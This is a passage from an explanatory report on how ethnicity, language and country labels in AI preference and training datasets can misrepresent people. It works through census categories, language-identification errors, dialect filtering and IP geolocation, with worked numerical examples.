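| Italy (531; 290) | Italian | 87.9% | 90.7% |
| | Foreign national | 12.1% | 9.3% |
| United States (672; 350) | White | 50.4% | 52.9% |
| | Black or African American | 11.9% | 9.7% |
| | Asian | 9.2% | 6.9% |
| | Hispanic or Latino | 7.4% | 13.7% |
| | Other | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| | Prefer not to say | 18.3% | 16.0% |

Brazil's categories are the ones in its census, where "yellow" means people of East Asian origin. The American list resembles the US census categories but has none for mixed, Native American or Middle Eastern raters. France, India and Italy have no "Prefer not to say" row, so either everyone answered or the label came from other information, such as language or citizenship.

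The French category "Immigrant" and the Italian category "Foreign national" can classify the same person in opposite ways. A man who moves from Morocco to Lyon and becomes French is still an immigrant under the official French definition. If he moves to Milan instead and becomes Italian, he is no longer a foreign national. His daughter, born after the move, would count as "Non immigrant" in France but could grow up as a foreign national in Italy, where birth does not automatically give her citizenship. Combining "Immigrant" and "Foreign national" into one minority group would therefore mix two definitions.

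"Indo-Aryan" and "Dravidian" are language families. Hindi, Bengali and Marathi are Indo-Aryan, and Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam are Dravidian. These categories put a Hindu in Delhi and a Muslim in Kolkata in the same group, and do not record caste. Speakers of Santali, Khasi or Manipuri, whose languages belong to neither family, presumably count as "Other". The Indian target may come from the CIA's *World Factbook*, which long described India as 72% Indo-Aryan, 25% Dravidian and 3% other. The balanced subset is within five percentage points of each figure.

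If Kavitha had settled in each of these countries and met the language requirements, she would count as an immigrant in France, a foreign national in Italy (because she is a French citizen), Dravidian in India and Asian in the United States. In Brazil, she might not find a category that fits.

### What "balanced on ethnicity" can mean

Within one country, a sample is "balanced" if each ethnic group's recorded share is close to a target. Zhang and colleagues report that every ethnic category is within 5% of its target. They seem to mean percentage points, because 7.0% of the balanced Brazilian raters are Black, compared with 10.2% of the population in Brazil's 2022 census. Under this rule, a group that makes up less than 5% of the population could be absent from a balanced sample. Brazil's subset has about two Indigenous raters, too few to learn anything about Indigenous Brazilians as a group.

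The margin also allows large differences between samples. The researchers published a second set of balanced subsets, limited to raters with at least ten conversations. Foreign nationals make up 15.3% of the Italian subset in that version and 9.3% in the other. In the United States subset, 16% preferred not to say, which makes it harder to compare with a target. Leaving them out makes the subset 63% White, 16% Hispanic, 12% Black and 8% Asian, but this assumes that people who declined to answer have the same mix of backgrounds as those who answered.

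In each of the five countries, "balanced on ethnicity" means only that the sample approximates a national target for whatever trait the researchers used there, so it doesn't make the groups comparable across countries. A developer who asked whether ethnic minorities prefer different responses would be comparing immigrants in France with Dravidian speakers in India, who number in the hundreds of millions and are the majority in several states. In their separate survey of 15,000 people, Zhang and colleagues matched the samples on race only in the United States.

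There is still a strong case for local categories. Mickel (2024) points out in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* that the same word can refer to different people in different countries. "Black" includes Aboriginal people in Australia but would not in the United States, and many South Africans of mixed African descent are "coloured" at home but would be Black in America. A single worldwide list would therefore only appear consistent. Raters are more likely to recognise themselves in local categories, which also make these differences visible. Local categories may also match the groups used in official totals and the lines along which people in each country face discrimination.

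This argument supports the Brazilian categories much better than the French or Italian ones. Brazilians use the census terms to describe themselves and one another, but few people in France would give "non immigrant" as their ethnicity. Immigration status and citizenship are imperfect proxies for ethnicity. For example, a French-born rater with Malian parents is correctly recorded as a non-immigrant, but that label omits the background the researchers wanted to represent.

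### Pooling groups from different datasets

Analysts who combine or compare datasets have to decide which groups count as the same. Saakyan and colleagues did this when they summarised the raters in their eight safety datasets, six of which record ethnicity. One row of their summary is "Asian":

| Dataset | Raters under "Asian" | Where the dataset's raters are from |
|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 53 | United States, India |
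| PRISM | 91 | 34 countries of residence |
| NLPositionality | 94 | 11 countries of residence |
| CREHate | 183 | Australia, United Kingdom, United States, Singapore, South Africa |
| DIVE | 254 | United Kingdom, United States |
| Severity | 803 | Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Philippines, Turkey, United States, Vietnam |

All the Asian raters in DIVE live in countries where Asians are a minority, while most of those in Severity probably live in Asian countries and belong to the majority. Some of the original datasets also distinguish South Asians from East Asians, and others do not. An analyst can merge the two groups to match the datasets with a single Asian group, but can't split that single group without asking the raters again.

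Saakyan and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each dataset, so this shared row does not directly affect their main results. It would matter if someone pooled the two groups. For example, if 40% of DICES-990's 53 Asian raters and 60% of Severity's 803 considered a response harmful, the combined figure would be 59%. This is almost the same as Severity's figure, but a developer might take it as the view of "Asians" in general. Even within Severity, the label combines Indians, Indonesians and Vietnamese.

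Filipinos are hard to classify even when the categories are broad. Mickel cites some studies that classify them as Asian and others that classify them as Hispanic. Some Filipinos identify culturally as Latino, although American schools and universities tend to treat them as Asian. If two datasets classify Filipinos differently, pooling them would split people with the same background into two groups.

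### Mixed, Middle Eastern and unlisted raters

Small groups often disappear before the analysis begins. Saakyan and colleagues used different rules for different datasets:

- In PRISM, they removed raters whose ethnicity was "Other" or "Prefer not to say".
- In DICES-990, they did the same and also removed raters with no ethnicity entry.
- In CREHate, they removed "Other" ethnicities with one or two raters, but kept "Mixed" as a group.
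- In Severity, they removed raters whose ethnicity contained "Other" or who were the only member of their group.

The statistical reason for removing very small groups is that if a group has only one member, a model can't distinguish the group's effect on ratings from the individual's. But removing these groups means the results describe only people whose identity was common enough in the dataset. If two Kurdish raters had written in their ethnicity, the CREHate rule would remove both, while the Severity rule would keep them.

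A PRISM participant who writes "american" and has no profile answer is labelled "Prefer not to say" by default and then dropped from Saakyan and colleagues' analysis. Her safety ratings may be usable, but they are excluded from a study of how ethnicity and culture affect such ratings because the answer she gave was ambiguous.

Middle Eastern raters are especially scarce. After the removals, the summary has only 21 among the 5,018 raters in the six datasets with ethnicity data: 12 in PRISM, 7 in CREHate and 2 in NLPositionality. Severity has none, even though it recruited in Egypt and Turkey. Its raters from those countries must be under a label such as White, Asian or Black, unless the rules removed them. Severity also recruited in Brazil but has no Latino row. Anyone who read only the ethnic summary would conclude that Severity contains no Middle Eastern or Latin American views.

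In the United States, classifying Middle Eastern people as White also makes it impossible to test whether a model works worse for them. Mickel notes that common fairness-checking software compares results between the groups in the data. For example, if the White group includes 50 Middle Eastern users and 950 others, and a model makes errors for 25% of the Middle Eastern users and 5% of the others, the group's overall error rate is 6%, which gives little reason to look further.

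Analysts can leave out mixed raters or count them in more than one group, and the choice can change the result. Suppose a system gives good answers to 90% of 50 white raters, 70% of 40 Black raters and 90% of 10 raters who are both. The gap between the white and Black groups is 20 percentage points if the analyst leaves out the mixed raters, but 16 if they count in both groups. Both calculations are defensible, so readers need to know which one the analyst used.

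### How often researchers explain their categories

Papers on algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated systems treat groups of people fairly, have often left such choices unexplained. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examined 60 papers from a leading conference in the field between 2018 and 2020. Only 13 (21.7%) gave any reason for their racial categories. Many discussed race without using specific categories, so a fairer figure may be the share among the 24 that did use them, of which 9 (37.5%) gave a reason.

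Those 24 papers used 14 different schemes. The most common, used in 11 papers, divided people into Black and white or close equivalents. None of the schemes matched the US census list exactly. Only three papers reported how they handled multiracial people. One put them under "mixed", another under "other", and the third excluded them. The paper with the "mixed" group reported results for seven groups, then five, then two. Its five-group version had no Asian or Hispanic category, and it was unclear whether those people had been moved to "Other".

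Abdu and colleagues sorted the reasons that researchers did give into five types: available data, technical limits, earlier research, scientific standards such as reliability, and relevance to the setting. They don't consider variation a fault in itself, since different problems may need different categories. Their percentages come from a small sample of fairness papers coded by one researcher, and can't be used to estimate how often the creators of preference datasets explain their choices. Mickel made the same complaint in 2024 but did not repeat the count.

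Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that researchers treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, when it depends on institutions and on how people treat one another. Their main example is the dispute over COMPAS, software that scores defendants for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica compared scores for Black and white defendants using records from Broward County, Florida. After hundreds of publications had cited the investigation, one of its journalists told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had determined each defendant's race.

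In *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018), Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes propose replacing racial categories with groups that an algorithm finds in data on segregation. They warn that using racial categories can reinforce an unequal system, while ignoring them lets a model reproduce existing inequality. Hanna and colleagues reply that people would still interpret the new groups as races, and that groups based on where people live may be unsuitable for studying courts or schools. They want researchers to choose a measure of race that fits the question, such as self-identification or how others see a person.

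Mickel proposes CIRCSheets, forms on which developers would document why they chose their categories and how people were placed in them. For Severity, such a form could explain how the Egyptian and Turkish raters were classified. PRISM and Community Alignment already provide much of this information, including reasons for their categories. PRISM combined groups for statistical power, and Community Alignment used the indicators for which figures could be found. Neither reason shows that people in the same group share values, or that the groups are the right ones for comparing preferences.

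## Assigning a language to a text

Hardly anyone who writes a web page or a message to a chatbot states its language, so developers who collect millions of such texts use language identification software, which guesses the language from the text itself. Developers use the guess to decide which texts to keep as English, Tamil or Slovak, and this affects whose writing a model learns from. Texts by speakers of small languages and dialects are the most likely to be mislabelled or left out of the data.

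### Codes for languages, scripts and regions

Most large collections use ISO 639-3, an international standard with more than 7,000 three-letter codes, such as tam for Tamil and ces for Czech. No strict scientific definition separates a language from a dialect, so Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) treated anything with its own code as a candidate language in *Omnilingual ASR*, which introduces a speech recognition system for over 1,600 languages. They acknowledge that speakers may divide their languages differently.

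The standard also has 63 codes for macrolanguages, which group related languages under one name. The code for Arabic (ara) covers Modern Standard Arabic (arb), Egyptian Arabic (arz) and many others. Chinese (zho) covers Mandarin and Cantonese, although someone who speaks only one cannot follow a conversation in the other. Malay (msa) covers 36 codes, including the one for Indonesian. An Egyptian Arabic text therefore has two correct codes, and anyone who searches a dataset for arz will miss any filed under ara. Keren and colleagues avoided macrolanguage codes wherever they could.

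A dataset can add a code for the writing system, so that cmn_Hant is Mandarin in traditional characters and cmn_Hans is Mandarin in simplified ones. Keren and colleagues sometimes added a third part for a variety without a code of its own. For example, roh_Latn_suts1235 is the Sutsilvan variety of Romansh, a language of Switzerland, in Latin letters.

Apps and operating systems mostly use locale tags, which add a region to the language, as in en-IN or zh-HK. The tag usually comes from phone or account settings, where it controls things like spelling and date formats, so it may not match the text. Someone whose phone is set to fr-FR may type in English. A message tagged zh-HK may be in Cantonese or standard written Chinese, and en-IN covers both Tamil and Hindi speakers, whether or not their English has any features particular to India.

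### How the software works

An identifier has to be fast to process billions of web pages, so most large projects use a simple design. Foroutan, Saydaliev and colleagues (2025), in *ConLID*, describe the version that they set out to improve:

1. The software splits each word into short sequences of characters. With sequences of three and a mark for each end of the word, "night" becomes _ni, nig, igh, ght and ht_.
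2. Each sequence has a list of numbers, called a vector, that the software learned in training. It averages these vectors, along with vectors for whole words, to represent the sentence.
3. A classifier turns the average into a raw value s for each language it knows, and then into a score between 0 and 1.
4. The software picks the language with the highest score. A developer can set a threshold and discard texts whose best score falls below it.

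The usual formula for the score of a language l is

score(l) = e^(s_l) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n)),

where n is the number of languages the software knows. Suppose a sentence gets raw values of 3 for Slovak, 2 for Czech and 0 for Polish, and the software knows no other languages. The scores are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. FineWeb2, a collection of web text in more than a thousand languages, has a threshold of 0.667 for Slovak, so it would accept this sentence. If the raw value for Czech were 2.5, the Slovak score would fall to 0.60 and the sentence would be lost, although Slovak would still be the best guess.

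The scores always add up to 1 across the languages the software supports, even when the text is in none of them, so a score of 0.71 does not mean that the label has a 71% chance of being correct. Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed (2026), in *AFROSCOPE*, explain that text in an unsupported language is either dropped or labelled as a supported language, often a closely related one. No score threshold can produce the right label for this text, because the software has no category for its language.

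Their tests of African languages suggest how much this matters. They report F1, which combines recall (the share of a language's texts that the software finds) with precision (the share of its labels that are correct):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

OpenLID, a widely used language identifier, had an average F1 of 0.83 on a benchmark with 54 African languages but 0.26 on one with 117. Kwon and colleagues consider language coverage a major reason for such differences. They built a dataset with 640 African languages, and their best identifier reached 0.78 on the 117-language benchmark.

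Even when an identifier supports a language, its training text may be very different from what people write online. Religious texts, mostly Bible translations, make up 73% of the sentences in African languages in one major training set and 95% in another. An identifier trained on scripture may not recognise the same language in a post about football.

### Why most labels for a rare language can be wrong

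Suppose 1,000 of a million messages are in a rare language, and an identifier correctly labels 95% of them but also gives that label to 0.5% of the other messages.

| | In the rare language | In other languages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Labelled as the rare language | 950 | 4,995 | 5,945 |
| Labelled as something else | 50 | 994,005 | 994,055 |

Only 950 of the 5,945 labels, about 16%, are correct. The software wrongly labels just 0.5% of the messages in other languages, but there are 999 times as many of these as messages in the target language.

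This problem can be hard to see in a benchmark with similar numbers of sentences in each language. With 1,000 messages in the rare language and 1,000 in others, the same software would correctly label 950 messages as the rare language and wrongly label 5. Its F1 would be 0.97, compared with 0.27 on the million messages.

Real identifiers can have much lower false-positive rates. Foroutan and colleagues report an average of about 0.022% on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 360 languages. At that rate, an identifier would wrongly assign the rare language to about 217 of the million messages, and 81% of its labels for that language would be correct. But if only 10 of the million messages were in that language, only 4% of those labels would be correct. The rate for a particular language may also be far from the average, especially if the language looks similar to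 a more widely used one.

A stricter threshold reduces false labels but misses more genuine text. If it cut the false-positive rate in the first example from 0.5% to 0.01% but found only 70% of the 1,000 rare-language messages, there would be 700 correct labels and 100 false ones, and 300 messages would be missing. The missing messages would probably be disproportionately short, informally spelled or written in a mixture of two languages, because such messages are harder to classify.

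The same arithmetic applies to any rare result, including non-English text in a dataset that is nearly all English. Kirk and colleagues ran langid.py, a free program that identifies 97 languages, on the 106,554 pieces of text in PRISM. It classified 105,229 as English and 1,325 as other languages. When they looked at the non-English results, they found that many were wrong, but they do not give a count. The program classified 43 chatbot responses as Latin. It classified 2.3% of participants' prompts as non-English, compared with 1.0% of chatbot responses. The prompts averaged 13 words, and the responses were much longer. Some participants may have written in other languages, but short texts also contain less evidence of which language they are in.

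A very low error rate could explain PRISM's false flags. If 0.5% of the texts were really in another language and the software flagged them all, misclassifying only 0.75% of the English texts would bring the total to about 1,325 flags, 60% of them false. Kirk and colleagues suggest that such mistakes may matter little. This is reasonable for PRISM, which published the flags next to the texts, but a developer who deleted every flagged text would lose English speakers' writing.

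### Closely related languages and unexpected alphabets

Some sentences belong equally to two languages, such as "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak. In *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) collected such sentences for four pairs of European languages. They searched news and Wikipedia text for sentences made up of words common in both languages, ranked them by how plausible they were in each, and asked native speakers or advanced students to check the best candidates. They then ran the sentences through four language identifiers, each of which can assign only one language to a sentence. The table shows the percentage of sentences assigned to each language of the pair, with the rest assigned to other languages.

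| Identifier | Czech / Slovak | Spanish / Catalan | Portuguese / Galician | Norwegian / Danish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 38 / 62 | 76 / 15 | 85 / 15 | 56 / 43 |
| OpenLID | 91 / 9 | 72 / 1 | 68 / 31 | 67 / 29 |
| GlotLID | 83 / 17 | 81 / 12 | 97 / 2 | 57 / 43 |
| GCLD3 | 71 / 21 | 55 / 34 | 50 / 47 | 44 / 50 |

Each sentence is correct in both languages of its pair, so neither label is wrong. The harm comes when a developer treats the label as information about the writer. If Czechs and Slovaks each wrote 1,000 such sentences, OpenLID would label about 1,820 of the 2,000 as Czech, including about 910 written by Slovaks. Classifiers usually favour the larger language, though fastText favours Slovak over Czech. The sentences average six to eight words and are deliberately difficult, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary text.

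Language identifiers can fail completely when a text is written in a different alphabet. Tichý and Libovický converted Bulgarian, Macedonian, Russian, Serbian and Ukrainian text into Latin letters. The identifiers were almost perfect on the original text, but fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID had an F1 of 0 on the converted text. GCLD3 still recognised much of the Russian and Bulgarian, with scores of 0.76 and 0.68, but failed on Macedonian and Serbian. All four also scored 0 on Kazakh in Arabic script. Software made the conversions, so they may differ from what people type. Still, many Serbs normally write in Latin letters, and Kazakhs in China use the Arabic script. *CHALIS* did not test Tamil, which Kavitha might well type in Latin letters to her relatives.

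Missing accents do less damage. Most of the identifiers kept an F1 above 0.80 on Czech, Slovak and Vietnamese text without them.

Related languages also account for many of the mistakes that Foroutan and colleagues examined. Their identifier gave Chimborazo Highland Quichua, a language of Ecuador, 15 different wrong labels, but in 60% of the mistakes the label was Southern Pastaza Quechua, a neighbouring language. Of the identifier's 3,448 mistakes on the human rights declaration, 99.6% confused languages written in the same script.

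Two good language identifiers can disagree about many of the documents in a real collection. Foroutan and colleagues compared their identifier with GlotLID, which had supplied the labels for FineWeb2. The two agreed on about 91% of documents in languages with plenty of training text, but on only 59% in the 273 languages with little. Without correct labels to check against, nobody can tell which was right. Foroutan and colleagues think theirs probably was in many cases, because it did better in their tests on languages with little training text. But it improved the average F1 across 30 such languages only from 0.74 to 0.77, which is weak support for preferring its labels on the 41% of documents where the two disagreed.

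### Checking labels by hand

The best-known check of language labels is *Quality at a Glance* (2022), by Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues. They judged 100 random samples from each of 205 language-specific collections in five public multilingual datasets, using a list of errors simple enough for people who did not speak the language to apply. Over 8% of the samples were in the wrong language, as Tichý and Libovický recount, and another 10% were not language at all. Collections in smaller languages tended to be worse.

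More recent collections have the same problem. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026) applied this method to Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. A native speaker judged 100 random examples from each collection. In collections that pair Lombard with a translation, a bad translation also counted as an error.

| Collection | Entries | Usable | Repetitive filler | Wrong language, non-language or wrong translation |
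|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB (Lombard–English) | 8,725,803 | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| HPLT 3.0 | 1,608,399 | 12% | 1% | 87% |
| Glot500 | 342,156 | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| CulturaX | 4,793 | 7% | 93% | 0% |
| FLORES+ dev (Lombard–English) | 997 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The text labeled Lombard included Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese in HPLT 3.0, and Romanian car advertisements in Glot500. The CulturaX text was in Lombard, but nearly all of it was computer-generated Wikipedia entries about towns and stations. With 100 examples, the estimates are rough, and the usable share of HPLT 3.0 could plausibly be between 7% and 20%. FLORES+ is a small benchmark translated by hand, so a language identifier can do well on it and still fail on web text.

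Even the genuine Lombard text mostly represented the western half of the language area. Eastern spelling systems accounted for 3% of the valid text in HPLT 3.0 and about 15% in the benchmarks. The code lmo is correct for Lombard from both Milan, in the west, and Brescia, in the east, but a model trained on this data would learn mainly the western varieties. Signoroni and Rychlý classified the spelling with software and checked only part of its output, so these shares are less certain than the figures for quality.

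Slovak, with five million speakers and much more text online, is in far better condition. For *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026), an AI agent searched the 26.5 million Slovak documents of FineWeb2 for systematic defects, and a native speaker judged samples without knowing why each document had been picked. One of the agent's rules flagged 0.12% of documents, or roughly 32,000, as suspected Czech text labelled Slovak, and the native speaker confirmed a defect in about half of the 17 judged. Another rule flagged 0.17% as mixtures of Czech and Slovak, and 17 of the 21 judged were defective. The study does not estimate how much Czech text these rules missed. Other language identifiers disagreed with the Slovak label on 3.12% of documents, but that figure includes cases where the label was right.

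People assign wrong codes too. Keren and colleagues paid companies to record native speakers of hundreds of languages, then asked speakers working for a different company to check a few recordings and transcripts. These checks covered 206 languages and found wrong codes in 20. Some codes were wrong because a language can have several names, and someone who cannot find one of them on the official list may invent a code without realising that the language already has one. Others were wrong because people confused a spoken language with a sign language that has a similar name, such as Hausa (hau) and Hausa Sign Language (hsl).

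The checkers examined at most five audio files and ten transcripts per language, and Keren and colleagues warn against generalising from so few. The result therefore does not mean that 10% of the recordings had the wrong code. But the wrong entries can't be attributed to identification software, because the project had hired native speakers.

### Dialects without a label

Language codes leave out many differences that matter to speakers. African American English, which many but not all African Americans speak, has its own grammar but no ISO 639-3 code. In *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) found that language identifiers classified tweets resembling it as non-English more often than tweets resembling white Americans' English. Tweets misclassified this way are left out of English datasets and don't belong in any other language's dataset.

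Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for African American English in 12 collections used to train language models. The dialect made up between 0.0009% and 0.18% of documents, far below its speakers' share of the US population. They also tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters, and most were more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans than African American English.

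These counts of African American English texts depend on another imperfect label, assigned by a classifier trained on tweets matched to the racial make-up of the neighbourhoods they came from. Three native speakers checked a sample and found features of African American English in 45% of the texts that the classifier scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those it scored above 0.9. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and names of artists, such as Lil Wayne, so the classifier had partly learned to detect topic rather than dialect. One lyric it selected appears to be in Nigerian Pidgin, a separate language with its own language code.

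Nigerian Pidgin can have the opposite problem, because software mistakes it for English. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark meant to help small languages, had more than 80 volunteers label web text in 109 languages. The researchers then used langid.py, which PRISM also used, to remove stray English lines. The software wrongly removed so much Nigerian Pidgin, Shona, Southern Sotho, Irish and Scottish Gaelic that they exempted these languages from the filter.

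Even native speakers sometimes labelled the same Arabic text differently. At least two volunteers labelled each of 67,625 lines in *CommonLID*, and they disagreed on 2,137, or 3.2%. About 59% of these disagreements were between kinds of Arabic, such as Modern Standard Arabic and Egyptian. In some cases the labels were compatible, because one person had chosen the macrolanguage and the other a specific variety. In others the line may have fitted both labels, because the varieties overlap and writers mix them. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues kept both labels, and consider it a serious limitation that their scheme treats each line as having only one.

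The overall disagreement of 3.2% is low partly because of how Ortiz Suarez and colleagues chose the texts. Volunteers saw only documents that existing identifiers had already assigned to a language. The benchmark therefore excludes writing that all of those identifiers missed, which probably contains a disproportionate share of dialect, unusual spelling and Latin-letter versions of other scripts. The researchers accepted this because asking volunteers to search random web pages for a rare language would have been hopeless.

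Almost all of PRISM's text is labelled English, but its participants lived in 38 countries. Kirk and colleagues expect they used various forms of English, and note that information about which ones is not available. Country of residence is a poor substitute, since a Nigerian and a Scot who both live in London may write differently. An analyst can compare how Nigerians and Americans scored chatbot responses, but can't tell whether a participant gave a low score because the chatbot misunderstood her English.

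### Texts that disappear before anyone rates them

Developers who take prompts from web pages or chat logs usually reduce the collection in stages. They may keep only texts that a language identifier labels English, remove those containing words on a block list, apply a quality filter, and then draw a sample for raters. Raters can object to a bad response in the sample, but they have no way to object to the removal of prompts they never see.

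The block list used to filter C4, a large collection of English web pages, removes any page that contains certain words, most of them sexual or offensive. By Deas and colleagues' counts, the list cut the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%. The number of documents that their classifier labelled African American English fell from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%. The classifier also picked up lists of rappers' names, so the loss for actual African American English could be higher or lower.

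The block list also made sentences without a form of "to be", such as "he running", much rarer. They had been the most frequent feature of the dialect before filtering. Deas and colleagues suggest that the effect may differ by region and class.

Losses at several stages add up. Suppose that 50,000 of a million English chat messages are in a dialect. A language identifier rejects 10% of these and 2% of the others. A block list then removes 37% of the remaining dialect messages and 8% of the remaining others, as in C4. The dialect's share falls from 5% to 3.2%, so a sample of 1,000 prompts would contain about 32 in the dialect instead of 50. The evidence for such losses comes from web pages used in the first stage of training a model, and these studies include no measurements for prompts that raters later judged. Chat messages are often shorter than web pages, which would make their language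 harder to identify.

Restoring everything a filter removed could also do harm. According to Deas and colleagues, more than a quarter of the African American English texts in C4 may be inappropriate for a model to produce and may reinforce stereotypes, although their three annotators agreed very little about which ones. Some of the texts seemed to be imitations of the dialect, including social media posts by companies.

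RewardBench, a common benchmark for reward models made up of preferred and rejected responses, also does not record the dialect of its texts. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) manually inspected a selection of them and ran the same tweet-based classifier on all the texts it used. Both methods suggested that the texts are mostly in the English associated with white Americans. A reward model could therefore do well on this benchmark even if it gave low rewards to good answers in African American English.

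## Inferring country and culture from traces and text

Many people whose writing is in AI datasets never fill in a profile. Researchers can still assign a country or culture to their texts by looking up a network address, mapping the language to countries, or having a language model read the text. Nobody asks the writers to confirm the result. Proxy errors arise mainly because these methods describe different things, but researchers often treat all the results as facts about the writer.

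Suppose Kavitha, who is in Singapore this month, asks a chatbot in English what to wear to a wedding in Chennai, in southern India.

| Method | Likely label | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up her network address | Singapore | The place where she connects |
| Mapping the language to countries | The United States, the United Kingdom or another English-speaking country | The language of the message |
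| Having a model extract the culture | India | The topic |

Each method has worked as intended, but none gives France, where she lives, or Sri Lanka, where she was born.

### Locating a network address

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to share their conversations. In just over a year they collected about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. Users did not need an account, so the researchers had no profiles to draw on. They looked up each address in GeoLite2, a free database from MaxMind, and recorded a country and a state. Before publication they replaced the addresses with codes to protect privacy, so outsiders can't repeat the lookup with a better database.

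Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Prefix*, explain that databases such as GeoLite2 divide IP addresses into ranges of consecutive numbers and give each range one location. This usually gives the right country because, according to MaxMind's *IP geolocation accuracy*, regional registries assign large blocks of addresses to internet providers, most of which serve a single country. MaxMind also uses its own data on where networks are active.

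MaxMind puts its accuracy at over 99% for countries, "especially when excluding VPN usage", but at only 55% to 80% for states or provinces. Its *Geolocation accuracy* gives about 80% for American states, so roughly one in five of WildChat's American state labels could be wrong. Accuracy for cities varies greatly by country. According to MaxMind's *GeoIP® accuracy comparison for locations worldwide*, the paid database places 96% of addresses in Armenia within 50 km of their true location, compared with 64% in Australia and 55% in Algeria.

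Independent tests support the figure for countries. Nabi and colleagues checked GeoLite2 and three rival databases against 37,302 observations from schools and measuring devices at known locations in 175 countries. Each database gave the wrong country for less than 1% of them, but the errors were concentrated in a few places. GeoLite2 placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States, which made up at least 44% of its country errors.

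Errors within countries were much more common. The four databases were off by more than 100 km for 66–72% of observations in Africa and 53–61% in Asia, compared with 9–20% in Europe. GeoLite2's median error was 13 km for fixed connections and 204 km for mobile ones, because mobile operators spread the same range of addresses over large areas. Country labels are therefore more reliable than state labels, especially where most people go online by phone. Older datasets need more caution. *Differences in Online Course Usage and IP Geolocation Bias* (2019) summarises two studies from 2011 which found that databases placed too many addresses in the United States.

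These tests measure whether a database can locate an address, but the person using that address may be somewhere else. Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that appeared in more than one place, to exclude shared connections and virtual private networks (VPNs). A VPN sends a person's traffic through another computer, so the database gives that computer's location. If a chatbot has 200,000 users in the United States and 2,000 in Iceland, and 1% of the US users connect through a server in Iceland, half of the users labelled "Iceland" will be in the United States, even if the database locates every address correctly.

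WildChat's users had unusual reasons to hide their location. Russia, mainland China and Hong Kong accounted for 30% of the dataset's IP addresses, although OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in any of them. WildChat's free website would have attracted people there, and some who used a VPN would appear under another country.

Several people can also share one address, for example in an office or university. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) treated each coded address in WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger release, as one person. To remove shared networks, they dropped addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, and those with more than 161 conversations. This removed 3,099 addresses, about 0.2%, but 677,000 conversations, or 21%. They also found many nearly identical prompts that seemed to come from automated programs. The country label for these prompts may be the location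 of a data centre.

The opposite problem occurs when one person uses several addresses. Zhao and colleagues found that some users' addresses changed during a conversation, probably because their internet connection had changed. Someone who starts a conversation at home and continues it abroad could receive two country labels.

The Moral Machine, an earlier and much larger dataset, also relied on geolocation to identify respondents' country of residence. Visitors to its website decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, and Awad and colleagues published about 40 million of these decisions in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). Websites normally geolocate visitors by their network address, so a French tourist who answered from a hotel in Tokyo would count as a resident of Japan.

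### Turning a language into a country

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, used the Moral Machine's results to evaluate language models. For their dataset, MultiTP, they translated 460 similar dilemmas into 107 languages and put them to 19 models. They recorded how often each model spared, for instance, the young over the old or the larger group over the smaller one, and compared six such shares with those of human respondents:

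misalignment = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₆ − h₆)²]

Here m is the model's share and h the human share. Identical choices give 0, and the maximum is √6, or about 2.45.

Jin and colleagues have human answers labelled by country and model answers labelled by language. For a country with several languages, they propose averaging the model's scores in those languages, weighted by the number of first-language speakers. They note in an appendix that their main analysis does not use this country mapping, so the mapping's faults matter mostly for results on particular countries.

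India shows how strongly the weights can affect the result. The published list gives India two languages, Hindi and English. In the 2011 census, about 528 million Indians had Hindi as their first language and only about 260,000 had English. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.51 in Hindi and 0.58 in English. A simple average would be 0.545, but the weighted average is 0.51 because English gets less than 0.1% of the weight. Yet over 100 million Indians speak English as a second or third language, and they may be particularly likely to use it with a chatbot.

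*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) lists the ten languages in which the Moral Machine's website was available, and Hindi is not one of them. Most Indian respondents therefore probably answered in English. A score for India would compare a model's choices in Hindi with the choices of people who read the dilemmas in another language. This difference could affect the comparison, since Costa and colleagues found in *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014) that people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language.

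The list of countries and languages also treats minorities and migrants inconsistently:

- Tamil appears only under Sri Lanka, although most Tamil speakers live in India.
- Malayalam, the main language of the Indian state of Kerala, appears only under Oman, where many people from Kerala work.
- The United Arab Emirates has only Arabic, so the languages of its many South Asian residents don't count.
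- The United States and Australia have only English.
- Ethiopia has only Oromo, which is not among the 107 languages, while Amharic is among them but appears under no country.

Mapping Tamil to Sri Lanka happens to give the right country of birth for Kavitha, but it would give the wrong one for nearly every Tamil speaker from India.

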